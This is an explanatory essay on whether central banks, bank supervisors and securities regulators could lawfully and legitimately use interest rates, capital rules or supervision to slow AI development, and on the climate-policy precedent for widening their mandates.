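# Whether using financial regulation to slow AI exceeds regulators' mandates

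## What financial regulators are for, and how they could slow AI

Financial regulators are public bodies that oversee money, banks and securities markets. Legislatures create them, set their goals and let appointed officials decide how to use their powers day to day. The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly depend on the markets these officials oversee. *The AI Threat to Financial Stability* (Judge, 2026) describes a decisive shift in how AI companies pay for data centers, from the technology giants' own cash flow to the capital markets. Anyone who could make that money scarcer or more expensive could in principle slow the construction of computing capacity, and therefore the training of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day.

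Some researchers want governments to be prepared to slow AI this way. The 2026 proposal *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* lists reasons for doing so: evidence of catastrophic risk, mass unemployment, or a feedback loop in which AI software improves faster than society can adapt. AI safety here means preventing severe harm from AI systems, whether people misuse them or the systems act against their makers' intentions. Critics object to using financial regulators for this purpose because legislatures gave them financial goals. A central bank that restricted lending for AI because it feared the technology would be taking on a goal that no legislature gave it, which critics call mandate creep.

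### The bodies and their goals

A mandate is the set of goals and powers that a legislature gives a public body. Congress set the goals of US monetary policy in one sentence, reproduced on the *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives* page of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank). The Fed must keep the growth of money and credit in line with the economy's long-run potential, so as to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. In that sentence, Congress addressed total credit and did not ask the Fed to choose which industries receive it.

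That sentence doesn't mention financial stability, but in its *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* (2025), the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee reasons that lasting employment and price stability depend on a stable financial system. Judge calls financial stability the Fed's "de facto third mandate". A Fortune commentary, *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (2026), goes further and argues that it should sometimes rank above the other two. Some lawmakers want to narrow the mandate instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve’s Mandate* (2026), a House committee in May 2026 took up a bill, H.R. 5396, that would leave price stability as the only goal.

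The European Central Bank (ECB) already works under something close to that. Under the EU treaties, its primary objective is price stability. Supporting the Union's general economic policies is what lawyers call a secondary objective, to be pursued only where this does not harm price stability. The Bank of England has a similar ranking for interest rates, with the government's economic policy second, and Parliament has separately told it to protect the stability of the UK financial system. All three central banks are independent, meaning that politicians may not instruct them in the use of their delegated powers, above all in setting interest rates. The Federal Reserve's *What is the basic legal framework* describes independence as one of three pillars, along with goals fixed by statute and accountability to Congress and the public.

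Bank supervisors have a narrower concern. In the United States the Fed shares the work with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks, and with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The standard all three apply is safety and soundness: whether managers run a bank prudently enough for it to survive its losses. Their best-known tool is the capital requirement, the minimum share of a bank's risk-weighted assets that its owners' money must fund. In symbols, the required capital is

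*K = k × w × L*,

where *L* is the loan, *w* the risk weight that regulators assign to that type of loan, and *k* the required ratio. Take some round numbers for illustration. On a $100 million data-center loan with a weight of 100 percent and a ratio of 10 percent, shareholders must fund $10 million. At a weight of 150 percent they must fund $15 million. If shareholders expect 12 percent a year while depositors and bondholders accept 5, the additional $5 million of equity costs the bank $350,000 a year, and the borrower would have to pay about 0.35 percentage points more interest to leave the bank as well off as before.

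Rules of this kind can protect a single bank or the financial system as a whole. Using them to protect the system is called macroprudential policy. For example, regulators may require all banks to build up extra capital during a credit boom, even if each bank looks healthy on its own.

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 to watch for such system-wide dangers. The Treasury Secretary chairs it and the heads of the financial agencies vote on it, but the Congressional Research Service (2025) stresses that it is not a regulator. It mostly recommends action to agencies that have the power to act, or to Congress when no agency does. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 5322. Council authority*, its purposes include identifying risks that arise "outside the financial services marketplace". A danger that starts in the AI industry therefore qualifies if it threatens the stability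 of the US financial system.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC, oversees the sale and trading of shares and bonds. Its mission is to protect investors, keep markets fair, orderly and efficient, and help companies raise capital. That last goal fits poorly with any plan to deprive an industry of funds.

| Body | Goals | Main levers on AI finance |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, as monetary authority | Maximum employment, stable prices, moderate long-term interest rates | Policy interest rate |
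| European Central Bank | Price stability; then, without harm to it, support for EU economic policies; as supervisor, safe and sound banks | Policy rate; supervision of the largest euro-area banks |
| Bank of England | Price stability, then the government's economic policy; stability of the UK financial system; safe and sound banks | Policy rate; capital requirements; supervision |
| US bank supervisors (Fed, OCC, FDIC) | Safety and soundness of banks | Capital requirements; examinations and guidance |
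| Financial Stability Oversight Council | Identifying and responding to threats to US financial stability; market discipline | Recommendations; placing nonbank financial companies under Fed supervision |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Investor protection; fair, orderly and efficient markets; capital formation | Disclosure rules; enforcement |

### From an investor's dollar to a trained model

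Suppose a pension fund puts a dollar into a private credit fund, a pool that makes loans outside the banking system. The credit fund lends the dollar to a special-purpose company, which exists only to own one data center. The lender accepts a borrower with no history because a large technology company signs a long lease on the building or guarantees part of the debt. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, reports that the Fed found leases, guarantees and long-term contracts supporting such loans across the industry, with chip designers and the largest cloud companies often adding equity. According to Judge, roughly half of the dollar goes to chips. An AI laboratory then rents the machines and trains a model on them.

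Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes the sequence as finance → infrastructure → capability → productivity. The scheme is conceptual, and Herrera has not tested it against data. In this scheme, financial regulators act on finance, two steps before the capability that worries AI safety advocates.

A higher policy rate acts at the start of the lending chain. It raises what the pension fund can earn on safe government bonds, so the credit fund has to offer the pension fund a higher return and charge the data center more. It affects every lender, as well as home buyers and shopkeepers, because the Fed cannot limit the rate to one industry. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Fed already has to serve two goals with this one tool, which is awkward whenever inflation and unemployment are both high. Using the rate to slow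 AI would add a third goal.

Capital requirements constrain lending only when a bank holds the loan. In the example, the pension fund and the credit fund bypassed the banks, though a bank may well have lent to the credit fund. Banks do help finance the business as a whole. According to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026), the Fed put the largest US bank holding companies' exposure to technology firms, data-center developers, computing finance vehicles and utilities at close to $1 trillion. But Bowman (2025), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress in *Supervision And Regulation* that nonbank lenders keep gaining share without facing the same capital rules. Getlen (2026), in *The Newly Proposed Rules on Banks’ Capital Requirements*, reports that alternative lenders accounted for about half of new US construction lending as of January 2026.

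US regulators are moving toward looser rules. The ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) describes three March 2026 proposals that would lower capital requirements for banks of all sizes, in part to boost lending. The Fed's board voted 6–1 to release them for public comment.

Supervisors can also pressure a bank without writing a rule. An examiner may ask why so many of its loans depend on a single tenant, or doubt the resale value of three-year-old chips, and the bank may lend less to avoid trouble. The OCC came close to this on November 13, 2026, when it warned banks of credit risks in AI infrastructure. It listed several sources of risk, including opaque funding arrangements, rapidly depreciating hardware and opposition to data-center projects (Hill, 2026, *OCC Flags Credit Risks For Banks In AI Infrastructure Boom*).

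The Oversight Council could extend such supervision beyond banks. It can place a nonbank financial company under the Fed's supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. This requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary's. Congress gave the Council a list of factors to weigh, nearly all of them financial, such as leverage, off-balance-sheet exposures and reliance on short-term funding. The list ends with any other "risk-related factors" the Council thinks appropriate, but all the factors are there to help it decide whether the company could threaten financial stability.

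Disclosure rules apply when a company sells shares or bonds to the public. If the technology company in the example had to disclose what it owes under its leases and guarantees, investors might charge it more for funding, or they might buy anyway. An investment ban is much blunter, because it stops the pension fund or the credit fund from making the investment at all. Nothing in the table above clearly covers a ban on financing a whole technology, which would normally need its own statute.

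Most of these tools have little effect when a cloud company pays for a data center out of its own profits. There is no loan for a supervisor to question, and a higher interest rate changes only what the company could have earned by investing the money elsewhere.

### The same rule for different reasons

Bank supervisors might raise the risk weight on data-center loans from 100 to 150 percent because they expect defaults. This would slow AI a little, but only as a by-product to which the supervisors are indifferent. If the loans turn out to be sound, or if developers replace debt with equity, the reason for the higher weight disappears and construction can go on at full speed. Most current calls for action are likewise about financial risk and do not depend on AI being dangerous. Judge asks whether data centers will earn enough cash to repay creditors on time, and deliberately separates this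 from the question of whether the technology is transformative. In an editorial, Bloomberg (2026) urges the Oversight Council to look for concentrations of leverage and regulators to insist on ample equity.

Supervisors might instead raise the risk weight openly for AI safety, announcing that they want fewer large training runs. The quality of the loans would then be irrelevant. Supervisors would have as much reason to target a data center with no debt problem as a shaky one, and perhaps more, because the sound one is more likely to be finished.

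The remaining possibility is that officials want fewer training runs but say they expect defaults. Courts call this pretext. It is the hardest case to recognize from outside, because the published rule and its reasons may be identical to those of an honest credit judgment. One practical test is to ask what would make the officials withdraw the measure. Evidence that the loans are sound should satisfy a supervisor who is worried about defaults. If officials respond to that evidence by finding a new financial reason for the measure, there is cause to suspect pretext.

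An official may sincerely hold both worries. Planning publicly for a crisis is not pretext either, because anyone can read the argument and oppose it. For example, Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator told Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that an AI crash would be a policy opportunity that could lead to reform of the technology sector.

Whatever its motive, a measure raises separate questions of law, legitimacy and effectiveness. It is lawful if the legislature has granted the power and the agency has used it for a permitted purpose and followed the required procedure. Legitimacy concerns who ought to decide. A regulator may act within its legal powers and still settle a matter that voters never gave it to decide. The Fed's rate-setting committee calls transparency and accountability "essential in a democratic society" in its *Statement on Longer Run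 Goals* (2026). Effectiveness is an empirical question of whether the measure slows frontier AI meaningfully and whether the delay makes anyone safer.

Whether a measure is lawful and legitimate is a separate question from whether it would slow AI. Congress could enact a surcharge on bank loans to AI developers, which would be lawful and have a democratic basis, but borrowers could avoid it within months by turning to private credit. If examiners privately discouraged every large bank from making these loans, construction might slow far more, but their actions would be much harder to defend as lawful or legitimate.

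### Who has proposed financial levers for AI safety

Very few people have proposed using financial regulation to slow AI, and none have developed the idea far. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Slowing AI*, includes "Decrease investment in AI labs" in a long list of possible interventions, as one way to limit the computing power that labs can buy. The entry names no regulator or instrument, and Stein-Perlman calls the post underdeveloped and does not endorse everything in it. He also remarks that AI safety advocates tend to assume they must persuade politicians, when "technocrats could largely suffice". He was writing about government interventions in general, but if financial regulators slowed AI without politicians being persuaded first, they would be doing exactly what critics of mandate creep object to.

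The most developed idea comes from *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, which Denton (2025), a Bank of England employee, wrote in a personal capacity for the staff's blog. Denton notes that AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little human oversight, need access to payments to do much in the economy. Banks and card networks already screen payments for money laundering and sanctions. Denton suggests that authorities could also register the wallets that agents control, cap what they spend, flag unusual transactions and, in an emergency, cut an agent off. These controls would restrain AI systems after their release but would not restrict investment in new ones. Denton suggests that consumer regulators could register the wallets, or that a new authority could take on the whole task. He would consider giving a central bank the emergency controls for situations that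 may affect financial stability, which would keep its role tied to a financial goal.

Other writers on slowing or steering AI focus on different tools. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a cap on the computing power that companies devote to research, a progressive tax below the cap and a limit on single training runs. GovAI's *AI Policy Levers* reviews the powers the US government might use over AI for national security, and ranks foreign investment restrictions as the second most likely to be used, after federal research spending. These restrictions act on money, but their stated purpose is security.

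A separate group of proposals borrows the design of bank regulation and has nothing to do with bank regulators. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, takes Basel III, the international bank-capital standard that followed the 2008 crisis, and rebuilds it for AI systems that laboratories use internally. Where a bank has risk-weighted assets, a model *m* has "effective compute-at-risk":

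*ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m)*.

*C* is the effective computing power used in training. *A* measures the model's autonomy and *R* its reach into other systems, each on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models in the sector. Because the terms are multiplied, a powerful but completely isolated model would score near zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value of *R* for models above a capability threshold. A laboratory must hold a larger buffer if its model scores high or does poorly in tests of how consistently it behaves safely.

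Mehta's "buffers" are safeguards rather than money set aside: network isolation, limits on the tools a model may use, slower deployment, and independent audits. They tighten across the sector when capabilities surge, much as bank buffers rise in a credit boom. An export-control office and a technical standards body, both in the US Commerce Department, would run the scheme. It would begin as a voluntary pilot because neither has the authority to compel reports. Mehta's plan therefore has its own mandate problem, but it doesn't involve the Fed or the SEC. A literal capital requirement for AI laboratories would be a different matter. Banks must hold capital because their losses can fall on depositors and spread to other lenders, and a laboratory that takes no deposits and makes no loans does not pose that danger in the same way.

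No regulator in the table appears to have claimed AI safety as a goal. The Fed has come nearest to a general policy on AI, and it has kept to the language of its statute. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, told a House committee in July 2026 that the Fed was watching AI's implications for employment and inflation (FedScoop, 2026). The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) page links the Fed's new AI task force to the same two mandates. The task force's leaders are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and the economist Charles Jones, who is on leave from Stanford at the AI company Anthropic.

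## The argument that unelected regulators must keep to financial goals

People who think financial regulators should leave AI safety alone start from the fact that voters cannot remove a central banker. They argue that a democracy has only one good reason to shield officials from elections: to keep a promise that politicians would struggle to keep. Even then, the legislature should set a clear goal that most people share, and it should not leave the officials large choices about who gains and who loses. Choosing how fast AI advances means making such choices without a clear or shared goal. They conclude that an independent regulator should not make them, even where its legal powers would allow it.

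### Why legislatures delegate

The standard example of a promise that politicians find hard to keep is low inflation. Suppose a government controls inflation, *π*, and chooses it after workers and firms have agreed wages on the basis of the inflation they expect, *πᵉ*. Inflation above that level makes labor cheaper for a while and raises employment, which helps at the next election. A textbook version gives the government a loss to minimize:

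*L = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ)*

The first term is the cost of inflation, and *b* measures how much the government values the temporary boost to jobs. Once wages are set, the government does best by choosing *π = b*. But workers expect this and ask for wages to match, so the country ends up with inflation of *b* and no additional jobs. An official with no election to win and a *b* of zero would deliver stable prices at the same level of employment.

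Economists call this problem time inconsistency. *Mission creep, democratic accountability and central bank independence* (Lastra, 2024) lists it among the arguments that led countries around the world to make their central banks independent in the 1990s. Paul Tucker, who held senior posts at the Bank of England until 2013, told Fox (2018), in *A Central Banker’s Plea for Less Power*, that politicians need to deliver something for voters in the short run, however committed they are.

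Tucker does not think expertise alone justifies independence. He points out in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, that experts can publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. This applies to Stein-Perlman's remark that technocrats could largely suffice for slowing AI. If regulators understood AI better than Congress does, Tucker would say they should advise Congress.

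### Tucker's conditions, applied to AI safety

In his 2018 book *Unelected Power*, Tucker sets out seven conditions that a policy should meet before a legislature hands it to an independent agency. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them in full. The conditions cover public policy in general, so they can also be applied to a goal of slowing AI.

The legislature must first be able to specify the goal in a form that outsiders can monitor. An inflation target of 2 percent meets this test, but nobody has an equivalent for a safe pace of AI progress. If Congress set a ceiling on the computing power used in a single training run, it would have made the real decision itself, and the agency enforcing the ceiling would hardly need independence. Tucker (2018), in lecture slides on the book *Unelected Power*, adds that a specific objective makes it harder for politicians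 to change policy through the people they appoint. Under a general instruction to keep AI progress safe, a chair who feared the technology and a chair who admired it could take opposite measures and both claim to be following the statute.

Society's preferences must also be reasonably stable and concern a major social cost. Severe harm from AI would meet the second condition, but people disagree about how likely it is and what they would give up to prevent it. Tucker thinks the public broadly agrees on the purpose of financial stability policy, and he contrasts this with environmental policy. The public has had much less time to form a settled view of AI than of the environment.

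Of the conditions, AI safety best meets the third, that there be a problem of credible commitment. A government might promise to stop dangerous training runs, then back down because an election is close and a rival country is catching up. As with inflation, breaking the promise brings benefits now and harm later. Laboratories that expected the government to back down would keep building. Tucker does not treat such problems as sufficient grounds for delegation because, he concedes, they occur in every part of government. Otherwise, he warns in The Regulatory Review, legislatures could end up delegating almost everything to bodies like the Fed. His condition also involves committing to a "settled policy regime", and there is no settled AI policy.

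Fourth, people must be confident that the instruments will work, and experts outside the agency must be able to judge the results. Higher interest rates reliably reduce spending, but a higher capital requirement on data-center loans may only move the loans to private credit funds. According to Money and Banking, regulators are still far from being able to predict how much macroprudential measures will affect even the financial system, which they were designed for.

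The fifth condition, and the most damaging for an AI safety goal, is that an independent agency should not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or choices that materially shift political power. Slowing AI would hurt the owners of chips and laboratories, and probably also patients and consumers who would have benefited from new products. It might temporarily protect workers whom AI would otherwise replace. In an August 2026 speech (Federal Reserve, 2026), Kevin Warsh asked how the gains from AI would divide between owners of scarce assets, such as AI labs and chipmakers, and businesses and consumers, and what AI would mean for workers. A regulator who set the pace of AI would be helping to decide these questions, which Warsh raised for economists to study.

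Tucker's condition excludes policies that require the agency to choose the winners. It cannot exclude every policy with winners and losers, because interest rates also shift money between savers and borrowers. A central bank can raise rates without judging whether savers deserve to gain, but to choose a speed for AI it would have to weigh the harm it might prevent against the benefits it would delay.

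Sixth, the legislature must be able to oversee the agency through its committees. Congress can compare inflation with the target, but it cannot monitor bank supervision in the same way because supervisors keep information about individual banks confidential. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it inconsistent with democratic values even when supervisors pursue ordinary prudential goals. If examiners quietly discouraged lending for AI, a committee would struggle to find out that they were doing so or to judge whether the pressure was excessive.

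The last condition is about reputation. Independent officials stick to their goal partly because society esteems those who achieve it, as when a central banker gets credit for bringing inflation down. If slowing AI prevented a disaster, people would see the unfinished data centers but not the disaster that was avoided. Financial stability has much the same problem, so this condition alone could not rule out AI safety as a goal.

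If a policy cannot meet the conditions, Tucker thinks it sensible to leave it under political control. His principles are therefore compatible with a severe slowdown of AI, as long as elected politicians choose it.

Congress could add AI safety to the Fed's goals, but Tucker would allow an agency several missions only if they are intrinsically connected, each meets the conditions separately, and combining them gives materially better results. Emergency lending and bank supervision are connected. A central bank that lends to banks in a panic has to know which of them are sound, so it wants some influence over their supervision beforehand. Emergency lending doesn't require it to know whether an AI model is safe.

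The argument is also weaker for regulators under more political control. Tucker counts the Fed and the FDIC as independent agencies but not the SEC, because Congress approves the SEC's budget every year. Giving an AI goal to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury Secretary chairs, would raise fewer democratic problems than giving one to the Fed's rate-setting committee, though Congress would still have to assign it.

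Tucker has separate rules for disasters. An agency should try to consult key elected representatives before taking measures that are formally legal but "never remotely contemplated by legislators and the public". A higher risk weight on data-center loans, adopted for the sake of AI safety, fits that description closely. If the agency needs more power, the legislature or the elected executive should grant it and make the terms clear. Tucker also wants agencies to draw up extensive contingency plans for extraordinary measures within their existing powers. On this view, a central bank could study how it might restrict AI finance in an emergency, and publish the study, without claiming the right to impose those restrictions on its own.

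### What wider goals could do to the fight against inflation

A second argument is that a central bank with wider goals will do its original job worse and may lose the independence that the job requires. Lastra argues that if a central bank oversteps its mandate, or people believe that it has, it loses credibility. The public then has less trust in its commitment to control inflation, and people eventually question its independence. Lastra also cites Otmar Issing, once the ECB's chief economist, who told a House of Lords committee in 2021 that a broader mandate brings a central bank closer to the political agenda.

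Warsh (2025), in *Commanding Heights*, a lecture he gave about a year before he became chair, argued that this had recently happened to the Fed. He complained that it had behaved like "a general-purpose agency of government", taking up climate change and inclusion without the expertise or the authority to make political judgments about them. In his account, low inflation had long protected the Fed, and if it had lasted, politicians might have overlooked a fair amount of mission creep. When inflation surged, the Fed's wider ambitions left it more exposed. Warsh also blamed a belief that price stability would largely maintain itself, citing a 2021 lecture by Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England.

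Warsh does not show that the wider ambitions caused the inflation. His list of the Fed's errors also includes too much faith in economic models and too little attention to money and government spending, and any of these could have misled a central bank even if it had never mentioned climate. His political claim is more plausible, since a central bank that has just missed its target is politically weaker if it has also taken sides on other subjects. Jerome Powell, Warsh's predecessor, also stayed out of climate policy. In 2023 he set out the position, in Lastra's paraphrase, that it is not the Fed's role to be a climate fighter.

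In the ifo Institute's *Central Bank Swerving from Its Path* (2021), the German economists Clemens Fuest, Hans Peter Grüner and Volker Wieland argue that an ECB plan to favor the bonds of environmentally friendly companies would either fail or interfere with price stability. If investors see green bonds and other bonds as close substitutes, the prices of both move together and the preference achieves nothing. If they don't, the purchases affect industries unevenly and inflation becomes harder to manage. The purchases also have to be large to make a difference, but monetary policy may at times call for small ones. A central bank that tried to penalize the bonds of AI companies would face the same choice between a measure too weak to matter and one that interfered with its main task.

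The three economists also ask where such reasoning would end. Supporters of the plan said that climate disasters could disturb prices and the financial sector. The economists reply that wars and trade conflicts can do so too, and nobody is asking the ECB to conduct foreign policy to prevent them. An AI catastrophe would undoubtedly disturb prices and banks, but so would a pandemic, and that is no reason to have central bankers oversee virus laboratories.

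This second argument is mainly about interest rates. Lastra warns against equating supervisory independence with monetary independence, since central banks work more closely with politicians when they manage a banking crisis. Warsh goes further, seeing no reason for particular deference to the Fed on bank regulation. He thinks that its claims of independence there weaken its case in monetary policy. Capital rules and supervision are the Fed's most plausible tools for restraining AI. In Warsh's view, the Fed could keep its independence over interest rates even if Congress ordered it to use those tools to restrain AI.

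Lastra wants central banks' accountability to grow with their powers, through parliamentary reviews, audits and hearings, and outside evaluation. She does not conclude that they must return to a single narrow goal.

### The case that mandates are never narrow

Van 't Klooster and Monnet (2024), in *Mandates are Never Narrow*, a contribution to a symposium on the website Just Money, reject the critics' assumption that a central bank can simply stay within its mandate. A phrase such as "price stability" leaves officials to decide which prices to count and how quickly to bring them under control. Legislators use general terms so that central banks can respond to unexpected situations. Supervisors can also do harm by taking too little initiative, as they did before 2008, when they let global banks build up risk until a crash was all but unavoidable. Van 't Klooster and Monnet also do not think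 that a new mandate guarantees new behavior. Just four years after Congress gave the Fed its employment goal, the Fed under Paul Volcker fought inflation with a policy that drove unemployment to 11 percent.

They also doubt that neutral policy exists. The ECB used to defend its support for fossil-fuel companies by appealing to "market neutrality", a principle that they find has at best a shallow basis in the bank's legal mandate. A central bank that buys bonds in proportion to the amounts outstanding gives the most support to the industries that borrow the most.

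Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, reports that many Fed officials blame data-center construction for accelerating price increases. If they respond by raising rates, this will hurt home buyers more than large technology companies that fund construction from their own profits. The Fed would be following its mandate, but it would also shift part of the cost of the AI boom onto people who have nothing to do with it.

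The third reply is that inaction is a choice. Van ’t Klooster and Monnet argue that when a central bank declines to act, its mandate stays the same and it has used its discretion to leave things as they are.

How much of this applies to AI safety depends partly on the legal text. The EU treaties name environmental protection among the objectives that the ECB should support, so defenders of its climate policy can say that the goal was already in the law. The Fed's monetary mandate has no similar provision for the safety of technology. An official who claimed to find AI safety there would be adding a goal, however flexible the words "maximum employment" may be.

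The point about neutrality is right, but if present policy favors AI construction, somebody still has to decide whether to remove the advantage or turn it into a penalty. Inaction is also a choice only for those who have the power to act. A traffic judge who imposes no tariffs has not chosen free trade, because judges in traffic court cannot impose tariffs. A bank supervisor who sees weak loans to data centers can act on them, and should give the public a reason for leaving them alone. The reply therefore supports using financial powers for financial reasons, even when the result is slower AI, but it does not establish a power to slow AI for the sake of safety.

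Van 't Klooster and Monnet themselves ask for better authorization for goals beyond that. They welcome a more ambitious climate policy at the ECB, but object that the bank "effectively assigned itself a climate mandate" and largely avoided discussing it with the EU's political bodies. They want the European Parliament to request detailed impact assessments that compare new programs with the alternatives. Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, would also help specify and rank the ECB's secondary objectives by making proposals that the ECB could decline. A more ambitious reform would create a European Credit Council, which would have no decision-making power but would collect opinions from civil society and give Parliament its own expertise. They believe the United States could set up something similar. An American credit council could ask in public who is paying for the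 AI boom through higher interest rates and whether Congress is content with that, but it could not authorize the Fed to slow the boom.

The critics' argument is hardest to defend when a legislature fails to act in time. Tucker observes that passing laws is hard in the United States. Fuest and his colleagues answer that parliaments may seem overwhelmed, but that it is not the central bank's job to judge whether they are. Their answer is easier to accept for a harm that builds up over decades than for an AI system that might do something irreversible next month. Still, a legislature may have done nothing because it considered a slowdown and decided against it, and a regulator eager to act is badly placed to distinguish that decision from a failure to act. Financial rules also take time to make, so an emergency that left no time to consult Congress would usually leave no time for a new capital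 rule either.

### Neither advocacy nor opposition

Warsh promised at his confirmation hearing to focus the Fed more narrowly on prices and employment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh’s task forces are set to transform the Fed* (2026). He applied the idea to AI when he opened a conference at the San Francisco Fed on November 16, 2026. "Our role in all this is neither advocacy nor opposition," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US Fed’s Warsh says emerging technologies to have ‘significant impact’*. He said the Fed's responsibility was to recognize that widespread use of the technology would affect the economy and, in time, monetary policy.

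Fed staff had begun to work through several scenarios. In the best one, productivity rises, workers share the gains and the country stays close to full employment. In another, growth is strong but AI eliminates jobs instead of assisting workers. In a third, returns on AI investment disappoint, share prices fall and unemployment rises. All three concern output, jobs and markets. Warsh came nearest to AI safety when he said that AI strengthens everyone, including malicious actors. *Fed'den 3 aşamalı yapay zeka senaryosu*, in the Turkish magazine Ekonomist, reports that he gave this as a reason to think about vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. He was talking about preparing for attacks, and did not suggest that the Fed should restrain the companies that build the models.

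He was less neutral about national power. Mint reports that he suggested the United States could not remain a superpower without leading in AI, and admitted he was "not exactly impartial about American leadership". In his 2025 lecture he had urged the Fed to avoid positions on social and political issues unless they plainly threatened its core missions. AI's effects on jobs and prices pass that test, but it is hard to see how American leadership in AI does. Tucker similarly argues that when central bankers comment on wider policy, the connection with their mandate must be explicit and able to survive tough scrutiny.

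The objection to mandate creep applies to promoting AI as much as to slowing it. Congress has not told the Fed to win a technology race. Cutting rates to make data centers cheaper would be as far outside the Fed's mandate as raising rates to make them unaffordable, and Tucker's worry about unelected officials choosing winners applies equally to both.

Promotion may be harder to recognize, because an honest forecast can lead to the same decision. Warsh has long argued that AI could let the economy grow faster without more inflation, which would allow the Fed to lower rates. If he is right, doing so would be good monetary policy. He did not mention inflation in the November speech, even though it had accelerated the month before and many of his colleagues were signaling support for further rate increases. But one omission is weak evidence of a hidden aim, and the Fed's actions are evidence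 against one. In September it had raised its benchmark rate for the first time in three years, to between 3.75 and 4 percent. Suspicion would be reasonable if productivity growth disappointed and officials kept finding new reasons for low rates.

Senators have raised a related worry about Warsh's advisers. In June 2026 he announced five task forces, including one on productivity and jobs led by Andreessen, Jones and Sharma. At a Senate hearing on July 15, Tina Smith of Minnesota objected to all three leaders, noting among other things that Andreessen had made billions from AI and that Sharma had recently overseen thousands of layoffs. She suggested that workers who fear for their jobs might not find people likely to get richer from AI credible. FedScoop's *Fed won’t outsource AI decisions to task force helmed by tech titans* reports that Warsh said the decisions remained with him and his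 18 colleagues. "We’re the ones that have the dual mandate," he said. He praised Jones's research on how technology shocks help and hurt labor markets, and said he expected the task force to hear from affected workers and employers.

In the U.S. Senate's *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026), six senators welcomed the Fed's study of AI, which they thought bore directly on its employment goal. But they asked Warsh to add task force members who represent workers and have no financial ties to the industry. Three months later, Mint reported that the task force still had three members. Andreessen was due to close the San Francisco conference in conversation with Warsh and Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary.

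Warsh's defense is consistent with Tucker's view that experts should advise and officials with a mandate should decide. But Tucker also wants a community of experts outside the agency who can judge its work. Advisers with money in AI may know a lot about what the technology can do, but they have less reason than most to tell the Fed that AI's benefits are exaggerated.

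## How governments widen a central bank's goals, and what happened with climate

The objection to mandate creep is much weaker if elected politicians assign the new goal. In the EU and the UK, they can do this without changing the central bank's inflation goal, because the ECB and the Bank of England already have a secondary objective of supporting economic policy made by others. Both banks relied on this objective when they took up climate change, the closest precedent for AI safety.

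### The ECB's duty to support policies it did not make

The ECB's secondary objective comes from Article 127(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The ECB and the national central banks "shall support the general economic policies in the Union", "without prejudice" to price stability, to contribute to the aims listed in Article 3 of the Treaty on European Union. They must also respect an open market economy with free competition, "favouring an efficient allocation of resources".

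The ranking works like a choice in two steps:

*choose the measure a in A that maximizes S(a)*

*A* is the set of measures that would secure price stability, and *S(a)* is how much measure *a* supports EU policy. Suppose the ECB needs to buy €10 billion of bonds to bring inflation up to its target, and two baskets would do this equally well. It can then buy the basket whose issuers pollute less. If the cleaner basket would do less to raise inflation, it is not in *A* and the ECB cannot choose it. Nobody can measure the baskets' effects on inflation precisely, so officials have some freedom to decide what counts as equally effective.

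The word "support" also limits the ECB. The German Constitutional Court reads it to mean that the ECB may assist economic policy but not conduct its own. On climate, the ECB had a policy to assist because EU lawmakers had made climate neutrality by 2050 a legal obligation in 2021. But Article 130 forbids the ECB to take instructions from EU institutions or governments, so no politician can tell it which policies to support first. The ECB decides that itself, which is why van 't Klooster and Monnet complained that it had assigned itself a climate mandate.

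The central bank can choose from many goals in Article 3. Besides environmental protection, they include balanced growth, full employment and social progress. Article 3 also lists the promotion of "scientific and technological advance", which on a plain reading favors AI.

### The Chancellor's letters

British law has a similar ranking, but a minister fills in the details. The Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Treasury to define price stability and state the government's economic policy at least once a year, according to HM Treasury's *HMT monetary policy remit*. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, does this in a remit letter to the Bank's governor. The letter guides the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, and Parliament does not vote on it. The Bank told MPs in December 2026 that a yearly remit is unusual and that other countries review theirs perhaps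 every five years, according to ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026).

The Chancellor also writes to the Financial Policy Committee, which watches over the financial system as a whole. Its primary objective is financial stability, and supporting the government's economic policy is again secondary. The Chancellor can define that policy and recommend what the committee should consider. The committee must respond to each recommendation, but it may decline one if it gives reasons. Section 9C of the Act, as restated in HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), does not authorise the committee to act in a way that it thinks would seriously damage the financial sector's capacity to contribute to UK growth in the medium or long term.

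Parliament can add goals itself. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave two regulators a secondary objective of facilitating the UK economy's international competitiveness and longer-term growth. They are the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees markets and the treatment of customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. The Bank's governor told a House of Lords committee that the PRA took this objective into account when updating its guidance on climate risk (Bailey, 2026). The Act also requires both regulators to "have regard" to the country's net-zero target, which means they must consider it but may decide that other things matter more.

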